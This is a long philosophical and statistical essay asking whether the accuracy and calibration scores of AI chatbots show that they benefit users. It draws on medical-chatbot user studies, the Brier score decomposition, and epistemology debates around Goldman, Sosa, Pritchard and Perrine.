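# Do accuracy and calibration scores show that an AI system benefits its users?

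## Accuracy, calibration and the question of overall benefit

People rely on sources such as other people, weather forecasts, search engines and, increasingly, AI systems for information they cannot gather alone. Developers and researchers usually score these sources on accuracy, or how close their answers come to the truth, and on calibration, or how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of the claims a calibrated source makes with 70% confidence, 70% are true. It is a separate question whether good scores show that a source benefits its users. Philosophers have argued over whether true belief has any value outside inquiry, statisticians have proved theorems connecting accurate forecasts to good decisions, and experimenters have studied what people do with accurate advice.

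The developers of two hypothetical health chatbots, Alder and Birch, test both on 100 written cases, each with the patient's symptoms, history and habits set out in full. Alder names the right condition in 95 cases and Birch in 88. After both are released to the public, 40 of every 100 people who consult Alder about a real symptom end up with the right kind of care, compared with 60 of every 100 who consult Birch. Birch leaves its users better off despite its lower test score.

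These results are consistent because Alder had the whole case to work from in the test. A person with a headache types one line and may leave out the most important detail, that the pain came on within seconds. Alder responds to that line with five possible causes, and the user settles on the least frightening. Birch asks how the pain began and ends with a single instruction. This difference matters much more than Alder's seven-point lead in test accuracy.

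A chatbot can score much higher on its own than people do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. They assigned each person either to one of three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to whatever source the person would normally use at home. Working alone from the full text, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Llama 3 did best alone and Command R+ worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation with people. However, the margins of error overlap, and its users did not name more conditions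 than users of the other chatbots.

A difference between two scores can also disappear in use. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compared assistants that look up documents before answering. A model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion when both worked alone, but the gap closed when people worked with them. People can also fare differently with chatbots that share a model. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested two chatbots built on the same Google model. One had minimal instructions, and the other was instructed to take patients step by step through preparing for an appointment. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the step-by-step version felt prepared, against 57.0% of the rest. This result measures how people felt, and clinicians also rated the step-by-step version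 as more comprehensive, so the two chatbots are not a real-life equivalent of Alder and Birch. A more relevant finding is that clinicians' ratings of a conversation had no significant correlation with the ratings from the patient who had it.

### How testers score a source

Some sources give flat answers and others give probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines a credence as a person's confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. For flat answers, accuracy is the share that are right. For credences and stated probabilities, it is closeness to the truth, so a credence of 0.9 in a true proposition is more accurate than a credence of 0.6.

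A small example illustrates the main scores. Suppose a chatbot states the probability that each of ten patients needs same-day care. It gives 80% to five patients, three of whom turn out to need it, and 20% to the other five, one of whom does.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A patient with a forecast of 80% adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if they need care and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if they do not. The total for the ten patients is 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 2.20, so the Brier score is 2.20 / 10 = 0.22. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

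Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. In the 80% group the observed frequency is 60%, a gap of 0.20. In the 20% group it is 20%, so the gap is zero. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.10. Real systems state many probabilities, so testers sort the forecasts into bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, uses ten bins of equal width and cautions that the results are sensitive to that choice. Other testers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Scale Labs reports this kind of score for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, but ranks the models by accuracy.

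Resolution measures how well a source's forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. Four of the ten patients needed care, so the base rate is 40%. Of the patients given a forecast of 80%, 60% needed care, and of those given a forecast of 20%, 20% did. Both frequencies differ from the base rate by 0.20, so the resolution, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 0.04.

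In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how these quantities fit together:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms in full. Let a forecaster use K different probabilities over N cases. The probability P_k comes up n_k times, the event follows with frequency f_k on those occasions, and the base rate is b. Then:

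- calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b)²
- base-rate uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Calibration error here is the average of squared gaps, whereas ECE averages absolute gaps. For the ten patients it is half of 0.20², or 0.02. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the equation gives 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, the same score as before. The equation is exact as long as the forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities. Siegert notes that if testers bin a continuous range of forecasts, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score.

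Two other ways of forecasting for the same ten patients make a useful comparison.

| Forecasts | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five patients, 20% for five | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 60% for the same five, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

If 40% of patients have a disease, a forecaster who gives every patient a 40% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which patients to see first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Weather forecasters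 have long known about this problem. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) says in passing that calibrated forecasts are "not difficult to produce" if they don't need to carry any information.

Replacing 80% with 60% removes the calibration error without any new knowledge about the patients. This is why Zhu and Ebert, in their guide to forecast verification, say that a statistician can correct calibration afterwards but cannot improve resolution that way. Base-rate uncertainty depends on the patients, not the forecaster, so Brier scores from two tests with different base rates are not directly comparable.

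Among recent language models, accuracy and calibration tend to rise together, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the correlation "far from perfect". A model can rank first on one measure and much lower on the other.

### Being right and tracking the truth

All of these scores describe how a source did on the cases the testers happened to pick. Philosophers who study knowledge have generally wanted more from a belief than being right in the case at hand. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge is belief that tracks the truth. The best-known part of his proposal, the sensitivity condition, is that the person, using the same method, would not believe the proposition if it were false. The second condition is that the person would still believe the proposition if circumstances were slightly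 different and it were still true.

Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, gives the example of a meteorologist friend who always forecasts rain. In a week when it rains every day, the friend is right seven times out of seven. But the forecasts are insensitive, because the friend would still have forecast rain for Thursday if Thursday had been going to be dry.

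Later philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, preferred a condition called safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed it in that way and been wrong. A belief can be safe without being sensitive. In an example of Sosa's, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of an apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The belief is insensitive because the person would still have held it if the bag had snagged on the way down, but it is safe because the chute works well and a snag could not easily have happened. The meteorologist's forecasts might likewise be safe in the middle of a monsoon, when a dry day is a remote possibility, but in an English April they are neither safe nor sensitive.

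An AI system can pass a test without tracking the truth if the test questions were in its training data. A chatbot that has memorized the answer to a published case may repeat it even after someone changes the patient's age so that a different answer is right. A system can also pass because the test is lopsided. If 90 of 100 test patients need the hospital, a chatbot that sends everyone there is 90% accurate. Murphy's split would reveal this second problem, because the chatbot's resolution is zero, but it would miss the memorization, because a chatbot that has memorized the answers separates the tested cases perfectly.

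None of this requires a source to have a mind. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) holds that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as it can reliably track it.

### Scoring the user's belief

Philosophers evaluate sources by starting from the people who receive the information. The standard version of this approach is Alvin Goldman's, which he called "veritistic", from the Latin for truth. Veritism is the view that truth, or accuracy, is the only fundamental epistemic value, where epistemic value means goodness from the standpoint of inquiry and belief. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) calls a social practice intellectually good if, on average, it increases how much truth its users possess. Consulting a chatbot would count as a social practice in this sense, as would asking a friend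 or reading a newspaper.

The measure is the change in a person's credence in the true answer to a question that interests them, from before the practice to after it. If a user's credence in a proposition rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the practice scores +0.3 if the proposition is true and −0.3 if it is false.

For a group, Goldman takes the mean of its members' credences in the truth. In Olsson's example, four people have credences of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 in something true, and after the practice they have 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice scores +0.20, even though the person who started at 0.9 ends up further from the truth. Goldman then averages over many applications of the practice. He wanted to include possible applications as well as actual ones because a track record "may be partly due to various accidental features", a concern close to the worry about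 tracking.

A benchmark, by contrast, scores the source's output. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots' own 94.9% is such a score. The 34.5% is nearer to what Goldman had in mind, though the researchers counted the conditions people named rather than comparing their credences before and after. The accuracy of a source's output and its effect on users' beliefs can differ even when users read every word. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer without any sign of doubt, and a user who trusts them all will be wrong 30% of the time.

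Goldman also describes when a source can be expected to help. With Moshe Shaked, he proved that people's credence in the truth rises on average if they update by Bayes' rule and are right about how likely the evidence is in each case, provided that the evidence discriminates between the cases and they are not already certain. Suppose a user's credence that a symptom is urgent is 0.4, and a chatbot answers "urgent" in 90% of urgent cases and 20% of the others. A user who knows those rates moves to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75 on reading "urgent", and to about 0.08 on reading "not urgent". If the symptom is urgent, the user's credence in the truth will average about 0.68, a gain of 0.28. Goldman concedes that such rates are not easy to know. Someone who has them badly wrong can end up with less credence in the truth after consulting a source that is usually right.

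### Benefit compared with what?

Goldman's basic measure compares a person with their earlier self. A user who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 with a chatbot might have reached 0.85 with a public health website, and the chatbot would still score +0.3. Goldman allows for this by asking which of several practices would be best for acquiring truth. Assessing other kinds of benefit requires the same comparison with alternatives.

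Overall benefit is how much better off users are with a source than with what they would otherwise use, counting every effect on them. These effects include what they come to believe, the decisions they make, the time and money they spend, the worry or relief they feel, and what they learn or fail to learn. Overall benefit can be negative. Alder gets 40 of every 100 users to the right care. If 45 would have reached it with a search engine, Alder leaves its users worse off in that respect, however well it does on written cases.

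The measured benefit of a system therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people in the control group mostly used a search engine or went straight to websites they trusted, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly on the choice of what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The same issue arises in forecasting, where Siegert recommends judging a forecast against the best fallback that would be easily available without it. In Siegert's example, forecasts of European summer temperatures cut the average error score by about 0.08 of a degree compared with the long-run record, but by about half that compared with a simple projection from the previous year's temperature.

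Pleasing users is also different from benefiting them. In interviews for *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, several people compared a chatbot with a visit to the doctor and felt that an exchange without a prescription had no value. One found a chatbot that advised rest "too passive", though rest may have been the best thing for that person.

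### The argument from accuracy to benefit

People who cite a good test score as a reason to use a source are inferring that the source benefits its users overall. They seldom write this argument out, and it can take two forms.

The direct route goes by way of value alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the purely epistemic value of a state of belief from practical value, such as the value of having an umbrella when it rains. Philosophers also speak of value simpliciter, which is goodness without qualification, as opposed to goodness by the standards of one domain. A well-aimed poisoning is good by the standards of poisoning, and nobody supposes that this makes it good. The direct route needs accuracy to be unlike that:

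- Value premise: what is epistemically good is good simpliciter.

Sosa holds that epistemic evaluation is insulated from other values. On that view, people can judge a belief by epistemic standards whether or not true belief is good in any further way, so his thesis leaves this premise open.

The indirect route treats accuracy as a means. It would be open to someone who thought that true belief had no value of its own, and it has three premises:

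- Decision premise: better scores give better decisions. Each user has a decision threshold, the probability above which that user does better to act than not to act, and more accurate probabilities are supposed to put more people on the right side of it. Much of the mathematics concerns proper scoring rules, measures such as the Brier score on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credence.
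- Relevance premise: the questions scored are the questions that matter to the user.
- Uptake premise: users take up what the source has to offer, so that its answers, with the right degree of confidence, become what they believe and act on.

Both routes then need one more step, because a gain in accuracy or in decisions is only one entry in the total:

- Balance premise: no other effect of the source outweighs the gain.

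Goldman leaves room for exceptions to this one. Intellectual value, he writes, "can probably be trumped, in certain contexts, by other types of values".

Alder scores well but does not benefit its users, so anyone who thinks the story is possible has to reject a premise on each route. On the indirect route, it is the uptake premise, because Alder could produce the right answer but its users came away without it. On the direct route, it is the balance premise if Alder's accuracy had some value that the worse care outweighed, or the value premise if its accuracy had no value to begin with.

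## Sosa's claim that epistemic evaluation is insulated from other values

The direct argument from accuracy to benefit depends on the value premise, that whatever is epistemically good is good without qualification. Ernest Sosa's insulation thesis leaves open whether that premise is true. Sosa, who is best known for explaining knowledge as success that comes from the knower's own competence, set out the thesis in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), starting from how people judge things like art, sport and coffee.

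### Domains of criticism

Sosa observes that human beings are "zestfully judgmental" about nearly everything they do, and he calls each area in which they pass judgment a critical domain. Every domain has a fundamental good, and critics rank other things in the domain by their relation to it. In archery the fundamental good is hitting the target, and a steady hand is good because it helps archers do that. Sjölin Wirling (2024), in *No Virtuous Insulation*, uses the example of espionage, where the fundamental good is plausibly the secret collection of confidential information. Spies, operations and rules for working under cover are good or bad, as espionage, according to how they serve that end.

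A critic can do this without valuing the fundamental good. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes Sosa's example of an expert on guns who comes to find their use abhorrent. The expert no longer sees "any real value" in a good shot, but may still be a better judge of shots than anyone who loves guns. Similarly, taking most of the tricks in the card game whist may be too trivial to be worth anything, and assassinating someone is bad, but an onlooker who understands the activity can tell whether it was done skilfully. Sosa calls domains insulated because judgments within them leave open whether the fundamental good is worth anything.

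Sosa treats belief as another such domain, with truth as its fundamental good. A belief or a method of inquiry does well by epistemic standards if it stands in the right relation to truth. He commented "who knows?" in 2007 on whether truth is valuable absolutely.

Sosa leaves that question open, and so avoids a difficulty for philosophers who start from the value of truth. Suppose someone putting off work glances over a desk, half counting, and concludes that it has 18 motes of dust on it. Even if 18 is right, the belief is little better than a guess, and anyone would fault it. Grimm asks what could justify that criticism. Alvin Goldman and William Alston hold that true belief has epistemic value only on topics that interest people or matter to them. On that view, a true belief about the dust has no epistemic value, so it is hard to say what the careless counter did badly at. Michael Lynch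 holds that truth on any topic has some value, which explains the criticism but implies that knowing the number of motes is worth something for its own sake. Sosa can fault the counting by the standard of truth without saying what the answer is worth, much as the gun expert can fault a shot.

This is a good reason to think that epistemic judgments don't depend on judgments of value. Sosa doesn't use it to argue that trivial truths are worthless, and it wouldn't support that conclusion.

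### Small elephants and good spies

The logic behind insulation comes from Peter Geach's 1956 distinction between predicative and attributive adjectives. "Grey" is predicative because a grey elephant is an elephant and is grey, so it is also a grey animal. "Small" is attributive because a small elephant is small for an elephant, and it doesn't follow that it is a small animal. "Good" in "good spy" is also attributive. A good spy is good only as spies go, and may be a treacherous colleague and a bad friend.

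Geach thought that "good" always works this way and that nothing is just good. If he was right, "good simpliciter" is meaningless, so the value premise, which uses it, is neither true nor false. Most philosophers who accept insulation don't go that far. They allow that some things may be good without qualification and ask whether epistemic goodness helps identify them.

Michael Ridge turned Geach's distinction into a test for phrases that contain an adverb. A phrase of the form "is F-ly G" is predicative if it entails "is G", and attributive otherwise. For example, "brightly coloured" is predicative because whatever is brightly coloured is coloured, but "superficially reasonable" is attributive because a superficially reasonable plan may not be reasonable. Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Veritism and ways of deriving epistemic value*, defines insulation as the view that "epistemically valuable"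 is attributive. On this view, if something has epistemic value, it does not follow that it has value simpliciter.

Epistemic value could guarantee value simpliciter in two ways, and the insulation claim is true only if neither holds. Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, separates them with the example of crimson. Epistemic value might be a kind of value simpliciter, as crimson is a kind of red. Or it might be something different that always brings value simpliciter with it, as anything crimson takes up space although crimson is not a kind of taking up space. Lynch's view is closer to the second possibility if, as Sjölin Wirling reads him, he takes epistemic goods to be a necessary part of a good life.

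Vollmer (2024), in *Epistemic Value as Attributive Goodness?*, distinguishes an attributive reading of "epistemically valuable" from an idea it is easily confused with, being good of one's kind, as a sharp knife is good as a knife. Calling something superficially good doesn't mean that it is good as a superficial thing. Epistemologists also attribute epistemic value to glasses, newspapers and an extra cup of coffee, which belong to no obvious common kind. Vollmer suggests reading Sosa's domain values as hypothetical. An epistemologist supposes that true belief has some special value and works out what else would be valuable if it did. Benchmarks fit this description. If we suppose that it is good to be right about these 100 cases, Alder is better than Birch, and this ranking doesn't depend on whether the supposition is true.

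Insulation is therefore neutral about whether truth has value outside epistemic evaluation, though people sometimes take it to deny that value. Sjölin Wirling makes the point with chess. Someone who thinks that achievements are good in themselves may think that a hard-won checkmate is good in itself, but it would be good as an achievement, not because of the rules of chess. Duncan Pritchard, a veritist, takes a similar view of truth. In a passage Sjölin Wirling quotes, he says one can hold that truth is the fundamental epistemic good and also that its general value is only instrumental, "or indeed, that it has no value at all". Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped*, likewise claims only that accuracy is valuable from the epistemic point of view.

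Perrine objects that if Sosa's claim were true, nobody would have a reason to care about epistemic value. Sjölin Wirling argues that veritists who accept the claim lose their best explanation of why things other than truth are epistemically good.

### Do the stakes matter?

Philosophers use "insulation" for two different claims. The first, the stakes claim, is that practical stakes make no difference to how well a belief or a source does by epistemic standards. The second, the no-implication claim, is that doing well by those standards does not imply value simpliciter, which is the claim Ridge's test brings out.

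The stakes claim and the no-implication claim can each be true without the other. Someone who thinks every true belief is valuable can still agree that a belief is no less well supported because a life depends on it. A guild of assassins could require more reliable methods for more expensive contracts, so that the stakes affected its standard, but a killing that met the standard would still be worth nothing. If the stakes claim is true, it explains why testers can work out that Alder is right in 95% of cases without asking which patients had hay fever and which had meningitis. The no-implication claim bears more directly on scores, because it limits what anyone may conclude from the 95%.

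Sosa returned to both ideas in *Reflection and Security* (2019), where he describes domains as "properly sealed against external values". In one of his examples, a fielder makes a catch in a night-time baseball game under floodlights that could easily have failed while the ball was in the air. The catch is as good as it would have been under reliable lights, and checking the wiring is not part of the fielder's job. An attempt can be excellent by the standards of its domain even if it is, in Sosa's phrase, "unwise in the extreme". For example, a chess player who stays to finish a brilliant combination while the building fills with smoke is still playing very good chess, even though staying is a terrible decision.

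Insulation is easiest to see in games, which Sosa calls ludic domains, because their aims matter mostly to people who have chosen to play. In a practical domain such as farming, the aim is to meet a need that exists anyway, in this case the need for food. It would be strange to call a farmer's success worthless in the way that a whist player's might be. Yet the standards of farming don't settle what a harvest is worth. A farmer can grow a superb field of tobacco, and the neighbours may reasonably wish that it had failed. Inquiry is more like farming than like baseball, because people usually want information for some purpose. Sosa calls knowledge a valuable commodity, which is consistent with insulation as long as the value comes from outside the epistemic standards, for example from what knowledge does for people.

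In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa applied the stakes claim to knowledge. Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, argue that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. Navarro (2016), in *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act*, sees a threat of circularity in this view, because people would have to settle whether a belief was good enough to act on before they could say that they knew it, and whether they knew it before they could act. Sosa avoids the circle by distinguishing knowing something "full stop" from knowing it well enough to act on, which he calls actionable knowledge. Suppose someone reads in a dependable reference work that two medicines are safe to take together. They may know this full stop and still do well to ring a pharmacist before giving both to a sick child.

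Sosa's claim requires a standard of reliability for knowledge that does not vary with each person's situation. Success rates alone cannot provide one, because the rate that counts as reliable differs between activities. A basketball player who makes 40% of three-point shots, for example, is reliable enough for basketball. Sosa bases the standard for knowledge on memory and testimony. People store beliefs and pass them on without knowing what they or anyone else will later use them for. He therefore asks whether a belief is safe enough to store and share, regardless of the purposes of the person who first formed it.

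As Navarro stresses, Sosa concedes that the acceptable level of reliability depends on a community's needs and its members' abilities. Creatures with very different lives would have a different standard. Sosa therefore excludes the particular stakes of the person whose belief is being assessed, but what human beings generally need from one another's information can still affect the standard.

Navarro accepts that much but thinks that a person's task still matters, even when the stakes do not. In his example, Alice has a jumbled bundle of letters from the 1950s. Most of the writers feared that the government was reading their post and put in false information, but H. P. Gordon had no such fear and always wrote the truth. Alice reads in one of Gordon's letters that he has never met a Mr Clark, and believes it. If she is writing about everyday life in the fifties, she could as easily have picked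 up one of the dishonest letters, so her belief is true by luck. If she is writing Gordon's biography, she skips everyone else's letters, so her way of forming beliefs is highly reliable. The letter, the belief and the consequences of a mistake are the same in both versions, but her project changes which cases should be used to measure her reliability.

A defender of Sosa could reply that Alice's project matters only because it affects which letters she opens, as a locked drawer would. Her interests would then help cause her reliability without affecting the standard for judging it. This reply seems right about Alice, but it doesn't answer Navarro's more general point that a reliability figure means nothing until someone has said which cases it covers. Alder's 95%, for example, covers fully written cases but not one-line messages. None of this counts against the no-implication claim, because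 even a source that was reliable on exactly the cases its user faced would not be doing anything valuable for that reason alone.

### The wholly true encyclopedia

In *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, Sosa (2021) describes a source that fills its users with truths but is not an obvious good. He imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing the full contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and supposes that every sentence in it is true. Sosa denies that this would be an "unalloyed good thing, not even epistemically", and on the whole he thinks it deplorable.

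Sosa uses the brainwashing case against one part of Pritchard's veritism. Both philosophers hold that truth is the fundamental epistemic good, but Pritchard adds that all other epistemic goods are good as means to truth. Brainwashing someone with a perfect encyclopedia is about as effective a means to true belief as anyone could design, so if Pritchard's addition were a full account of those goods, the brainwashing should count as a great epistemic success.

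Sosa explains what has gone wrong by treating beliefs as attempts, which people judge by more than their success. Competence is better than incompetence, and success through competence is better than success through luck. These standards are also insulated from other values. Lee Harvey Oswald's shot at President Kennedy was an excellent shot even though it was an appalling act. A quiz contestant who guesses only needs to be right, but an oncologist who makes a judgment is trying to be right through competence, and Sosa calls that kind of success apt. The victims of the brainwashing believe the truth, but they did not reach it through their own competence.

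He contrasts this with thinking of beliefs as maps. An accurate map will get a traveller to the right town even if the cartographer was guessing, and the guessing doesn't make it a worse map. If beliefs were maps, Big Brother would have given everyone a perfect atlas, and no one would have epistemic grounds for complaint.

Pritchard, in *In Defence of Veritism*, answers that the case only works against a crude veritism on which every true belief counts equally and more is always better. He asks the reader to imagine acquiring all the knowledge in the encyclopedia with a click of the fingers. He thinks this would be very desirable, both epistemically and in general, but it would have limits, because a person could learn many facts about neuroscience this way and understand little of it. The brainwashed are in a worse position because they have no idea why they hold their beliefs. In one sense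 they are still better off epistemically than people who lack those true beliefs. But they lack a grip on how reality fundamentally works, which they would get by checking the beliefs and coming to understand them. Since that process would bring them further and more important truths, Pritchard sees no need for any fundamental good besides truth. He adds that reaching the truth through one's own efforts may also be good as an achievement, but he does not count that value as epistemic.

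Sosa and Pritchard are closer than their exchange suggests, as Pritchard himself acknowledges. A harder version of the case would separate their views. Suppose that Big Brother also implants the explanations, the evidence and a true account of how the beliefs arrived. The victims then have few further truths to gain by checking. Sosa can still say that something is epistemically wrong, because the victims did none of the work. Pritchard would have to say that they lack the value of an achievement, and that this value is not epistemic. It is hard to tell whether this is a real disagreement or a choice about how to use the word "epistemic". Insulating epistemic evaluation from other values makes it harder, because philosophers can then draw the boundary of the epistemic domain without asking what is worth having.

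For people who assess sources, the case shows a gap in measures that count only truths. On Goldman's measure, a person who starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of the encyclopedia's claims and ends up certain of them all gains 0.5 on every one, and no honest teacher could do better. Chatbot users, unlike victims of brainwashing, choose to ask and can notice when earlier answers turned out badly, and knowing which sources to trust is itself a competence. But if two chatbots give the same answers, one with reasons that users can follow and check and the other with no reasons, an accuracy test gives both the same score. Sosa would say that users of the first are more likely to be right through their own competence, and Pritchard that they are more likely to understand what they have learned. Either way, the score misses something that matters epistemically, even if other kinds of value are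 set aside.

### The value premise without its support

If insulation is correct, the value premise may still be true, but it does not follow from the meaning of "epistemically good". Someone who infers "this source does its users some good" from "this source gives its users accurate beliefs" is moving from one kind of evaluation to another, and needs a reason to do so. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, his later theory allows that a truth can be bad to have, all things considered, even when a person knows it "full well", the highest grade of knowledge in *Judgment and Agency*. Sosa leaves the question of whether the person should have looked into the matter at all to a separate field, intellectual ethics.

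One could justify the change by arguing that true belief is part of a good life, as Lynch believes. The direct route would then have a new premise, that true belief is good simpliciter, and would no longer depend on the belief's epistemic standing. Its defender would also have to specify how good true belief is and on which topics, and a test score shows neither. Even someone sure that truth is always worth something could not tell from Alder's lead over Birch how much better, if at all, Alder makes anybody's life.

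Insulation also affects whether accuracy can be weighed against harm at the end of the argument. Goldman's remark that other values can trump intellectual value suggests that accuracy can be weighed against, say, worse medical care. Vollmer notices that Pritchard sometimes writes this way too, and that it fits poorly with Pritchard's insulationism. Something that has value only by the standards of a domain has no weight outside it. Someone deciding whether to leave the burning building should not count the quality of their chess moves as a reason to stay. On this view, we should count only the harm to the people who used Alder and got worse care, until someone shows that their true beliefs were worth having for some further reason.

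Sosa's claim does not weaken the indirect route, because that route treats accuracy only as a means. For someone with a headache, the value of accurate information about it depends on what they do with that information.

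## Objections to insulation, and what would follow if they succeed

Critics of insulation reject one or the other of its two claims. Timothy Perrine and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling object to the no-implication claim, that doing well by epistemic standards does not imply value simpliciter. If Perrine is right, the value premise of the direct route is true. Other philosophers object to the stakes claim because they think what depends on a belief can affect whether it counts as knowledge.

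### Why anyone should care about epistemic value

Perrine asks whether epistemic value is a kind of value simpliciter, and whether having epistemic value implies having value simpliciter. On the formal conception, which he attributes to Sosa and Pritchard, the answer to both questions is no. On the hybrid conception, epistemic value implies value simpliciter but is not a kind of it. Perrine defends the simpliciter conception, on which the answer to both questions is yes. He is concerned with final value, which something has if it is appropriate to value it for its own sake.

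He begins with what he calls a flat-footed objection. Imagine someone who agrees that true beliefs have epistemic value and is completely unmoved. This person doesn't want true beliefs on that account, isn't pleased to come across them and does nothing to promote them. The argument then runs:

1. If the formal conception is correct, this person is making no mistake.
2. The person is making a mistake, even if only a slight one.
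3. So the formal conception is incorrect.

One might answer that true beliefs help people stay alive, so it is foolish not to want them. Perrine grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that true beliefs would help whether or not they had any epistemic value. Their usefulness is therefore a reason to care about true beliefs, not a reason to care that they are epistemically good. Pritchard says that it is right to value truth for its own sake from a purely epistemic point of view. But taking up a point of view doesn't make it appropriate to value whatever ranks highly from it. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, gives the example of a sadist's point of view, from which inflicting pain is good for its own sake. Someone who adopted it would still be wrong to value the pain.

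The insulationist's best reply is that the indifferent person isn't making a mistake. People rightly think badly of a parent who doesn't care whether they are right about their child's allergies, but because the parent is failing to care about the child. When a true belief matters to nobody, indifference to epistemic value is much less obviously a fault. Perrine's argument depends on its being one, and he says little to persuade anyone who doesn't already think so.

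Perrine's second objection doesn't depend on that conviction. Epistemologists disagree about what has fundamental epistemic value. Sosa counts apt belief as well as truth, and Richard Feldman can be read as putting justified belief in the place of truth. Perrine invents a rival kind of value, "epistemic**" value, which by definition belongs fundamentally only to justified beliefs. People could agree with Sosa about everything that has epistemic value and then decide to assess beliefs by their epistemic** value instead. Perrine argues as follows:

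1. Disputes about epistemic value are significant only if there is some reason to use epistemic standards instead of rivals like these.
2. If the formal conception is correct, there is no such reason.
3. So if the formal conception is correct, the disputes are not significant.

Pritchard could say that epistemic standards are special because they match the goal of inquiry. Perrine replies that one can just as easily define an activity called inquiry** whose goal is epistemic** value. Others could say that people already use epistemic standards and would find it hard to switch. Perrine answers that habits vary, and that a bolder community might prefer to try something new.

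This practical reply seems better than he allows. Chess has no special authority over a game with the same pieces and slightly different rules, but chess players can still argue seriously about whether a sacrifice was sound. Allan Hazlett is a veritist who suggests that the boundary of the epistemic domain depends on what theorists mean by "epistemic". He could say that people choose standards for a purpose and that some standards serve it better than others. The dispute would then matter because of that purpose. This may disappoint epistemologists who think the dispute is important in itself, but people choosing a chatbot already have a purpose.

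On the version of the hybrid conception that Perrine discusses, truth is the standard for beliefs because of what beliefs are, and nobody can escape the standard because nobody can stop having beliefs. He replies with the myth of Sisyphus, whom Zeus condemned to roll a boulder up a hill for ever. If Zeus had also given Sisyphus an inescapable desire to roll the boulder, there would be better and worse ways of rolling it, but it would still not be worth doing. It also doesn't help to say that whatever has epistemic value happens to have value simpliciter, because unless the two are connected, value simpliciter gives nobody a reason to care about epistemic value.

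These problems disappear on the simpliciter conception, which treats epistemic value as one kind of real value. It is then appropriate to care about epistemic value, and epistemic standards are better than invented rivals because they pick out something good. Gélineau accepts Perrine's case against the formal conception but rejects the simpliciter conception too, partly because many truths seem too trivial to be worth anything. He also warns against defending it on the grounds that people would always rather be right than wrong. Someone with no use for a toaster would still prefer that any toaster they acquired worked, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to want a working toaster. Similarly, people may prefer any belief they form to be true without having a reason to form it.

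Gélineau proposes that "epistemic value" is only a placeholder that marks the position of truth in an explanation of why some ways of forming beliefs are justified, without ascribing any value to truth. He still thinks that truth often matters, for example when a physician is diagnosing a patient. Insulationists can use his proposal to avoid Perrine's objections, since they can keep their standards and stop talking about value. But anyone who wants to use the value premise would still have to show separately that true beliefs are good.

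### Why veritists might need real value

Sjölin Wirling directs two arguments at veritists who accept insulation. Veritists say that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good, so they have to explain every other epistemic good by its relation to truth. The simplest relation is means to end. Good eyesight, for example, is epistemically good because it leads to true beliefs.

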